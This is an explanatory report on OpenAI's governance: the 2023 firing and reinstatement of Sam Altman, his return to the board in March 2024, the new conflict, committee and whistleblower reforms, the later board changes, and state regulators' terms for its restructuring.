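# OpenAI's March 2024 governance reforms and Sam Altman's return to its board

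## The firing, the return and the announcement of 8 March 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, answers to the board of a charity. On 8 March 2024 that board announced four changes to how it governs the company: new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict of interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It also returned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the board. An earlier set of directors had fired him and removed him from the board on 17 November 2023, but he had been running the company again since 21 November.

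The conflict-of-interest policy matters most because Altman invests widely and OpenAI does business with companies he partly owns. These include the payments firm Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, according to Axios's *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. It is hard to judge whether the March 2024 rules can handle such conflicts, partly because the announcement described each reform in a single line.

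### How a charity came to govern a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in any subject, benefits all of humanity. Donations were not enough. Altman later testified that OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

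In March 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times the money invested, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure.

OpenAI LP had around 100 employees then. By November 2023 OpenAI had about 800 and Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but a handful of nonprofit directors still had final authority. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission. The Foundation still controls the business because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can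 replace them at any time.

Much of the evidence about how this worked in practice comes from a lawsuit by Musk, who left the board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. A jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026 and rejected it (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses testified under oath, which gives their accounts some weight, but several appeared only in video excerpts, and each side had an obvious interest in making the other look untrustworthy.

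David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified about the duties of a nonprofit's directors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he told the jury that the board oversees the people who manage the organisation. Its main job is to choose the chief executive, evaluate that person's work and dismiss them if the mission is suffering. Directors owe the organisation care and loyalty and, because a charity has no owners, fidelity to its mission. OpenAI's lawyer attacked Schizer's ignorance of AI but did not dispute this description.

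An *independent director* is one who does not work for the organisation and has no tie to it that could sway their judgement. Rulebooks set different tests for independence, so a person can pass one and fail another. A *conflict of interest* exists when someone deciding for an organisation could personally gain or lose from the decision. It becomes a problem when the person hides it or makes the decision anyway, but having a conflict is not misconduct in itself. A *related-party transaction* is a deal between a company and either one of its insiders or a business in which an insider has a stake. If OpenAI buys electricity from a power company that its chief executive partly owns, that is a related-party transaction, even if OpenAI gets a good price.

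OpenAI's 2019 conflict rule allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in OpenAI LP, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might clash with the mission. The published rule did not restrict a director who had no stake in OpenAI but a large one in a supplier. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though Musk's lawyer later pressed him about an indirect interest through another company. Going by his Senate testimony, the rule would have left him free to vote.

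### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board announced that Altman would leave both his job and his board seat. In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published, the directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three whom the statement called independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as board chair and quit.

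The directors had told almost no one except their lawyers. Toner said this was because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine them if he had found out. Altman testified that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He also testified that he had warned them a blog post was a terrible way to break the news.

*Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (Deliso, 2024) reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. The letter is hard to read as a verdict on Altman, because the signatories had no details on which to judge his candour. Toner says staff heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. Some also stood to make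 a lot of money from an upcoming sale of shares, and others feared retaliation if they spoke against him. Murati's testimony partly fits this account. She accused Altman of undermining her, yet wanted him back in November 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

On 21 November the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive under what he called a "new initial board". Its members were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, who became chair; Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Neither Altman nor Brockman had a seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

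Under cross-examination, Altman told the jury that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He had therefore helped set the conditions under which the directors who would examine his conduct took office. But D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, stayed on, and the settlement included an outside review. In the messages that OpenAI published on Altman's return, Taylor promised to improve the governance structure and form a committee to oversee the review. On 8 December, Taylor reported that he and Summers were the committee and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale.

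### What the former directors say Altman kept from them

Toner supplied the missing examples on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). For years, she said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund under the company's name, while he "constantly was claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest". (OpenAI had listed Altman among the employees on its board in 2019, so if he did call himself independent, he presumably meant that he held no equity.)

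She also said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

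Toner's last example involved her own seat on the board. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic, a rival AI company, than to OpenAI, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The directors were already discussing his removal by then, because two executives had come to them that month with their own complaints and supporting screenshots. Toner conceded that Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but the directors argued that after years of such incidents they could not rely on him as their main source of information about the company.

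Toner's testimony in May 2026 was similar. The Verge's live blog quoted her on a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", and reported her view that no single act had led to the firing (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had not been surprised to hear of ChatGPT from screenshots, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Another entry in the blog gives Altman's lack of candour about his interest in the Startup Fund as the primary reason for his removal (Field and Lopatto, 2026). That is a reporter's paraphrase, while "pattern" is Toner's own word, so the explanation based on a pattern is probably closer to what she meant. Either way, the directors' grievances included a question about Altman's financial interests.

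McCauley's complaints were broader. She told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including resistance to oversight and lies, and that employees had begun to copy the dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about not being told about ChatGPT's release in advance. Her testimony corroborates Toner's, though she is hardly a neutral witness, since she is the mother of several of Musk's children and his lawyers represented her.

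Toner and McCauley also have a position to defend, since they lost their seats over the firing. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Sutskever is harder to discount because he regretted the firing and backed Altman's return, yet still testified in 2026 that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he regarded as a pattern of deception.

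Altman answered on 12 May 2026, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). SiliconANGLE (2026) carried a fuller version, in which he spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust". He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". He said he never received any money from the Startup Fund and had held the position temporarily, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and giving the position to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences.

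This reply is mostly about intent. A director can learn of a product launch from Twitter without anyone having meant to deceive her, and Altman may have had a good tax reason to hold the fund, but neither point explains why the board did not know about the launch or the fund. The jury's verdict does not help much here, because Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, and the jurors did not have to rule on what Altman told his directors in 2023.

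### The announcement

The new board declared the matter closed more than eleven weeks before Toner's interview. OpenAI's announcement of 8 March 2024 named three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined, bringing the board to seven. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Brockman rejoined as well, but the announcement names only Altman as returning.

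The board said it was making four "important improvements" to OpenAI's governance. It was adopting new corporate governance guidelines, strengthening the company's conflict of interest policy, creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors, and adding board committees. It named only one of the new committees, Mission & Strategy, which would work to advance OpenAI's core mission.

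The guidelines, hotline and committees were new. The board said it was "strengthening" its conflict-of-interest policy, which implies that one already existed, but it did not explain what was weak about the policy, what it had changed or whom the policy applied to.

The same page carried a summary of the outside review, released by the Special Committee of directors that had commissioned it. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" and said the statement of 17 November had accurately given the old board's reasons. The decision had not come from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers or business partners. The old directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems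 and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The review concluded that the firing was within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On the Special Committee's recommendation, the full board endorsed the rehiring of Altman and Brockman.

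The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" removal means only that the directors were free to fire him or keep him. Deliso read more into it, taking it to mean that the removal "wasn't warranted", as did Gerut, who took it to mean that the board should not have fired him. The published findings also do not settle whether he had been less than candid. When Toner went public, OpenAI responded by citing the list of things that had not driven the firing, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*. That list includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were the subject of Toner's complaint.

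The summary does not mention Altman's outside investments or the Startup Fund. WilmerHale may still have looked at them, since the committee wrote that the firm examined unnamed "additional issues" it had identified along the way. The subject had come up among people who had served on the board. Zilis testified that a potential deal between OpenAI and Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had invested, had troubled her because Helion had no product yet. She also complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened in 2023.

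The board may have had an innocent reason for tightening its conflict policy without mentioning any conflicts. Taylor had promised better governance in November, and new directors of a company growing this fast might well rewrite its conflict rules whatever the lawyers found. The review may also have found a problem that the board chose to fix quietly. The announcement does not connect the policy to any finding, so it is consistent with both explanations.

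## Altman's seat on the board

Altman ran OpenAI without a board seat from 21 November 2023 to 8 March 2024. Rejoining the board did not change his powers as chief executive, but it made him one of the people who supervise the chief executive.

### What the seat adds to the job

The nonprofit's original bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, show what a director can do. They appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's charity regulator. They are only a guide to the current rules, because they cap the board at seven directors and OpenAI has since appointed more.

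Under these bylaws, each director has one vote, and the board decides by a majority of the directors at a meeting, provided that more than half of those in office attend. A director can inspect the nonprofit's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. A chief executive can see most of the company's records anyway, so this right mostly gives Altman access to the board's own papers, presumably including any about him.

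The seat also gives Altman a place in the board's discussions. Without it, he would attend only when the directors invited him and leave when they asked. He has a right to notice of every special meeting, at least 48 hours ahead if the notice is given by phone or electronically. Other directors can still talk privately. Altman was on the board in November 2023, and four other directors planned his dismissal without his knowledge.

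Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors. The directors elect one another every year by majority vote, and they can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. The seat therefore gave Altman a say in choosing the people who could fire him. The 2016 bylaws do not bar him from voting on his own election or removal.

Altman's board seat gives him very little protection against dismissal as chief executive. Dismissing an officer without a meeting takes the written consent of every director, so his colleagues cannot fire him by surprise while he has a seat. But a majority of directors can first remove him from the board by written consent, without a meeting or notice.

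Altman's own vote would not have protected him much in March 2024 either. Dismissing him took four votes with all seven directors voting, and would also have taken four of the other six if he had stayed off the board. His vote mattered more on questions where the other six split evenly.

Directors also owe the organisation care and loyalty. Care means finding out what they need to know before they decide, and loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own. OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed to get its restructuring through, that the nonprofit's directors would show both and act in support of the mission. Altman already owed these duties as a company officer under Delaware law, but joining the board also made him responsible, with the other directors, for judging whether the management he heads is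 serving the mission.

### The board he rejoined

From 8 March 2024, the seven directors were Taylor (the chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo and Altman. Unlike Altman, the other six were independent in the narrow sense that they did not work for OpenAI.

At least two of the six had business ties to OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe platform. Both companies depend to some extent on OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about Taylor and D'Angelo as Altman's supervisors. This is not evidence that either has been lenient with him, and D'Angelo had voted to fire him.

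OpenAI (2024) announced Altman's return to the board in one sentence and gave no reason for it. In his statement, Taylor welcomed the three new directors by name and said their experience would help the board oversee OpenAI's growth, but he did not mention Altman. The closest thing to a justification is the board's decision, announced the same day, to endorse Altman's rehiring on the Special Committee's recommendation. But that decision was about his job as chief executive, and a board can think someone is the right person to run the company without wanting him on the board that supervises him.

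If the 2016 election rules still applied, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the only directors at the time, elected Altman. Taylor and Summers, who had made up the Special Committee, therefore oversaw the review of his conduct, recommended endorsing his rehiring and held two of the three votes on his seat. There may have been no one else to do it, but it meant the new directors had no part in the decision.

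### Whether he should have had it back

People who want a chief executive on the board usually argue first that it gives directors better information. Outside directors meet a few times a year and rely on what executives tell them. The 2016 bylaws protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from the nonprofit's officers. A chief executive with a seat has to answer questions in front of colleagues who share responsibility for the decision, and he can less easily claim afterwards that he did not know what the board wanted.

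The argument that a chief executive's seat keeps the board informed is weak in Altman's case, because he had a seat throughout the period that the former directors complained about, and they still learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board can also get information without relying on the chief executive. Gizmodo reported in December 2023 that OpenAI's directors were to get monthly documentation from its Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities in the company's models.

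A seat for the chief executive is also normal practice in American companies, and leaving Altman without one for long would have signalled to staff and investors that he was on probation. After the crisis of November 2023, the board may well have wanted to avoid that. But OpenAI differed from ordinary companies. The law firm Foley (2024) contrasted it with the typical Delaware corporation, where directors' roles are relatively clear. OpenAI's early backers had chosen a different structure because they thought that maximising profit could get in the way of the mission. Shareholders of an ordinary company can also vote out directors who make bad decisions, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. OpenAI's investors could not, and in March 2024 nobody outside the board had a vote on whether Altman or the people supervising him should stay.

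The objection to his return is mostly about why he had lost the seat. Sixteen weeks earlier, a board had removed him for not being candid with it, and the outside reviewers accepted that this was its real reason. Schizer told the jury that a charity board's main job is to oversee the chief executive. Musk's lawyer then asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. His answer depends on that assumption, which the trial did not establish.

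Much of the disagreement is over what the distrust was about. KTVU's *Live updates* reported Altman's testimony to the jury that he and the old board had "a big difference of opinion" in addition to the loss of trust. If the trouble was between particular people, replacing most of them could fix it, and the new directors had no reason to share their predecessors' grievances. If Toner was right that it was a pattern in how Altman treats whoever oversees him, changing the directors would not help, and a seat would put him closer to the people he had misled. The review's published findings are consistent with either explanation.

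The board adopted its new governance rules on the same day that it readmitted Altman, the person they would most need to constrain, so it had not yet seen whether they worked. It could have waited another six or twelve months, keeping Altman as a non-voting guest, with few downsides that are obvious from outside.

Some later evidence suggests that directors can hold the company back while Altman sits on the board. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed and had met no pushback. Those requests concerned safety, though, so they are weak evidence of how the board behaves when Altman's own money is involved.

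The importance of Altman's single vote can also be overstated. A 2026 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, treated the events of 2023 as proof that corporate governance can do only so much to restrain profit motives. According to the commentary, pressure from Microsoft forced out the board within days. This account leaves out the staff letter and that D'Angelo stayed, but its basic point holds. Altman's strength in November 2023 came from employees and an investor who were ready to follow him elsewhere, and he would have had it with or without a seat.

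### The board from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, OpenAI called the new appointments a first step towards a larger board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June 2024. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed on 8 August 2024. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025. Simo took a job running OpenAI's applications business in 2025 and later left the board. Summers resigned in November 2025.

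The restructuring of 28 October 2025 created a second board, so the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC now each have one, with mostly the same members. Every Foundation director at the time joined the Group's board except Kolter, who attends its meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". By June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors and the Group seven.

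The overlap worries critics because the two boards have different duties. As Foundation directors, Altman and his colleagues answer to the mission and the public. On the Group's board, they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security, where they must consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that if directors on both boards become mainly loyal to the business, the Foundation's power over it will be meaningless. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, said that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

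On 21 July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank. Robin Vince is chairman and chief executive of the American bank BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public. Both men have run large regulated businesses, which is useful experience for policing conflicts of interest in a listed company, but their companies also buy OpenAI's services. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

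In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on testing AI models for the US government. The Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the Group's board, which made him its second director without a vote on that board. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the Foundation to have two such directors within a year of the restructuring.

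After Christiano joined, the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the Group's board. Six of the eleven joined after Altman regained his seat: Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. Most of the people now overseeing Altman therefore joined while he had a say in choosing directors. How he voted on them is not public, and a director chosen with his support can still turn against him.

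*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note written before the July appointments, correctly described Altman as the "sole executive director on both boards", and this remained true afterwards. In June 2026, OpenAI listed Altman and seven independent directors. None of the three who joined later works for the company, and Brockman, its president, has no seat. Several of the other directors are chief executives of other companies.

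### Who can remove him now

Altman now has three positions that he could lose separately: a seat on each board and his job.

Under the 2016 bylaws, a simple majority of the Foundation's directors could remove Altman from its board, though OpenAI may have changed that clause along with the limit on the board's size. His seat on the Group's board depends on the Foundation, which appoints the Group's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. Bracy (2026) noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its 26% stake in the company and still control the board through these shares. Altman is one of the Foundation directors who decide on appointments to the Group's board, including his own. OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy, which might require him to recuse himself from decisions about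 his own seat.

Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can now also remove directors of the Group, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This brings OpenAI closer to the outside check that ordinary companies have, but it serves investors, who may object to a director for putting the mission first.

A separate rule governs Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter's account of documents that Schizer analysed for Musk, reported that the Group's October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the directors who are not employees. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Group had eight such directors after July 2026, so dismissal would take six votes and any three could block it.

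The rule makes Altman's job safer, but it also bars him and any other employee from voting on his dismissal. It would not have saved him in 2023, when all three outside directors voted to fire him. The Foundation can also get around the rule, because it can replace the Group's directors at any time. A majority of the Foundation's board could in principle replace the directors protecting Altman, though most of those directors would themselves vote on the replacement.

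### Musk's attempt to have a court remove him

In his lawsuit, Musk sought Altman's removal as an officer and director of OpenAI. The request to remove him as chief executive came late. *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (Perlman, April 2026) reported that OpenAI was objecting to a last-minute change that raised many new issues only weeks before the trial.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, after the two-to-three-year time limits on his claims had run out. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman's conduct justified removing him or whether his investments conflict with his duties as a director.

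Musk said on social media that he would appeal. To revive the removal claim, he would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. He would then have to prove that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

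## Governance guidelines and board committees

The first item on the board's list of 8 March 2024 was "a new set of corporate governance guidelines". Such guidelines set out how a board intends to work, including who qualifies as a director, what directors' duties are, and how the board will evaluate the chief executive and itself. They rank below the certificate of incorporation, which creates a corporation and states its purpose, and the bylaws, which set procedures such as notice and voting. Shareholders of an ordinary company have to approve most changes to the certificate and can usually rewrite the bylaws, but directors write and amend the guidelines on their own. A board can therefore use the guidelines to adopt stricter rules for itself than the law requires, and can remove those rules at its next meeting.

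### What a listed company has to publish

The New York Stock Exchange requires most companies listed on it to adopt and publish governance guidelines. The rules in NYSE (2003), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in November of that year, require the guidelines to cover seven subjects: standards for choosing directors, directors' responsibilities, their access to managers and outside advisers, their pay, their training, plans for replacing the chief executive, and a yearly review of the board's performance. According to the textbook section *Governance Guidelines*, the standards can go beyond independence to cover how many boards a person may sit on and how long they may serve. The responsibilities include attending meetings and reading the papers beforehand.

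A listed company must also state in its annual report or proxy statement that the guidelines and the main committees' charters are on its website, according to the law firm KMK Law's summary of later revisions. Nasdaq, the other big American exchange, does not require guidelines.

The New York rules mostly let companies decide what their guidelines say, so bland guidelines can satisfy them. Still, two of the seven required subjects would have mattered at OpenAI in 2023. The directors complained that they depended on Altman for information, and a guideline on access to managers could have given them a regular way to get it from others. A succession plan might have kept them from firing him with only an interim replacement, who soon wanted him back.

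These rules do not bind OpenAI, because it has no listed shares. In June 2026 it confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). As of that month, OpenAI's web page about its structure described the directors and the Safety and Security Committee, but it did not include the governance guidelines or name any other committee.

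The guidelines seem to exist as a formal document. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) refers to the company's "Corporate Governance Guidelines", which OpenAI Group cannot amend without the OpenAI Foundation's prior written approval. OpenAI Group did not exist in March 2024, so this is presumably a later document, and it is unclear how much of the 2024 text it retains.

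The approval requirement is a weak check because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so mostly the same people would propose and approve a change. The public might also never hear of a change. California's agreement lists changes that require 21 days' notice to the state, and amending the guidelines is not among them. Delaware's terms are broader and require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a major rewrite of the guidelines.

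### How a committee gets its power

A board creates a committee by resolution, appoints some of its members to it and usually adopts a charter that sets out its purpose and powers. Some committees only study a question and make a recommendation, which the full board can ignore. Others decide for the board on subjects it has delegated to them, and report their decisions afterwards.

As a director, Altman can argue and vote against a committee's recommendation when it reaches the full board, but he has no vote on a decision that the board has delegated to a committee without him. The board can normally take back a delegated power or change the committee's members, so even a strong committee depends on the board's continued support.

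OpenAI's structure page includes no committee charters. Outsiders know about the committees mainly from OpenAI's announcements, the two attorneys general and testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

### Mission and Strategy

The March 2024 announcement did not name the members of the Mission & Strategy committee or say whether it could decide anything.

The committee next appears in the California agreement, as a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its members must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that nothing about the frequency or content of these meetings was public.

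The meetings give the state regular access to some directors, which could help an official who suspected the company was drifting from its mission, but they give the committee no power over Altman. On the public evidence, the committee is advisory, and the agreement does not prevent him from being a member.

### Audit, pay and nominations

Large companies usually have three standing committees on subjects where managers have a personal stake. An audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and internal controls. A compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a nominating committee looks for new directors. In its March 2024 announcement, OpenAI mentioned "additional Board committees" without specifying whether they included these three.

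The California agreement requires OpenAI to establish Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance committees at OpenAI Group, "each comprised solely of independent directors". Altman is an employee, so he cannot sit on any of them.

The Group's own board determines whether a director's outside ties could compromise their judgement, and the agreement does not exclude Altman from that vote. A director whose company is a large OpenAI customer can qualify if the board decides the connection does not matter.

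It is uncertain whether the committees are working. The agreement sets no deadline for creating them. In its September 2026 compliance check of OpenAI, Not For Private Gain marked this item "compliance uncertain" because there was no public confirmation that the three committees existed or of who was on them. The group interprets the evidence critically, but OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the names of each committee's members.

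If the committees exist, they probably constrain Altman to different degrees. The compensation committee could set his pay without him present, which would matter most if OpenAI ever offered him shares. The audit committee reportedly reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, so it is the most relevant to his investments. The Group's nominating committee can at most suggest names, because only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors. The agreement does not require the Foundation, where Altman has a vote, to have a nominating committee.

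A share sale might not add much protection. The NYSE does not require a company to have a majority of independent directors, or independent pay and nominating committees, if a single holder controls more than half of the votes for directors. It still requires an independent audit committee. OpenAI Group would probably qualify for this exemption because of the Foundation's power over appointments. In that case, OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general would be the main thing keeping Altman off the pay and nominating committees.

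### The Safety and Security Committee

The board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the same day Toner's interview came out. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had resigned earlier that month and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

The committee that OpenAI (2024) announced had four directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman) and five employees (the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security). Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for OpenAI. Nakasone became the tenth member in June, when he joined the board.

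The committee could only advise the full board. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations, and OpenAI would then publish an account of what the board had adopted. Altman was helping to review processes he was responsible for as chief executive, and he could then vote on the recommendations as a director. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that his role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism. In the committee's defence, OpenAI's own staff knew the models best, and including executives does little harm in a body that only gives advice, though it would do more in one with a veto.

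On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee". Kolter, who had joined the board five weeks earlier, became the committee's chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Fortune (2024) reported Altman's departure, which OpenAI's post did not mention. Taylor and the five employees were also missing from the new list.

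The change came from the committee's 90-day review, which recommended independent governance, tighter security, more openness about safety work, more outside testing and a single framework for judging models. Altman was on the committee when it proposed the independent arrangement, which excluded him. It is not public whether he argued for it or only accepted it.

The committee's powers also grew. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major models, and it would approve the new safety framework. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. The wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself or needed the backing of a board that included Altman. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as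 having this authority and did not mention the full board.

The formal basis for these powers is a resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024. The California agreement calls it a "Unanimous Written Consent", so Altman must have signed it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which would show how far the committee can act without the rest of the board.

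### The attorneys general's terms

The clearest public description of the committee's powers comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI operates in California while its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity.

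Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. According to Delaware News, the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI abandoned that part after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. In October 2025, both agreed, with conditions, not to object to a revised plan.

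Under both sets of terms, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board but is entitled to receive the board's papers and attend its committee meetings.

California's agreement adds an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, which a contract between the Foundation and the Group must provide. Without that contract, the committee would be giving instructions to a separate legal entity, and the Foundation might have to enforce a refusal by replacing the Group's directors. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

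The terms specify who can chair the committee but do not require the other members to be independent or bar Altman from returning to it. The unpublished resolution of September 2024 may do so. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano do not, and Christiano joined the committee only in September 2026.

Several other conditions concern the boards as a whole:

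- The Group must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.
- The Group must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published one by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.
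- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a reduction of its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review important transactions at the Foundation's expense.

The California agreement is enforceable. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. But only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it, so employees, investors and the public presumably have to persuade the attorney general to act. Bracy, whose coalition opposed the restructuring, wrote in July 2026 that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but not its subject.

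### How the committee has used its powers

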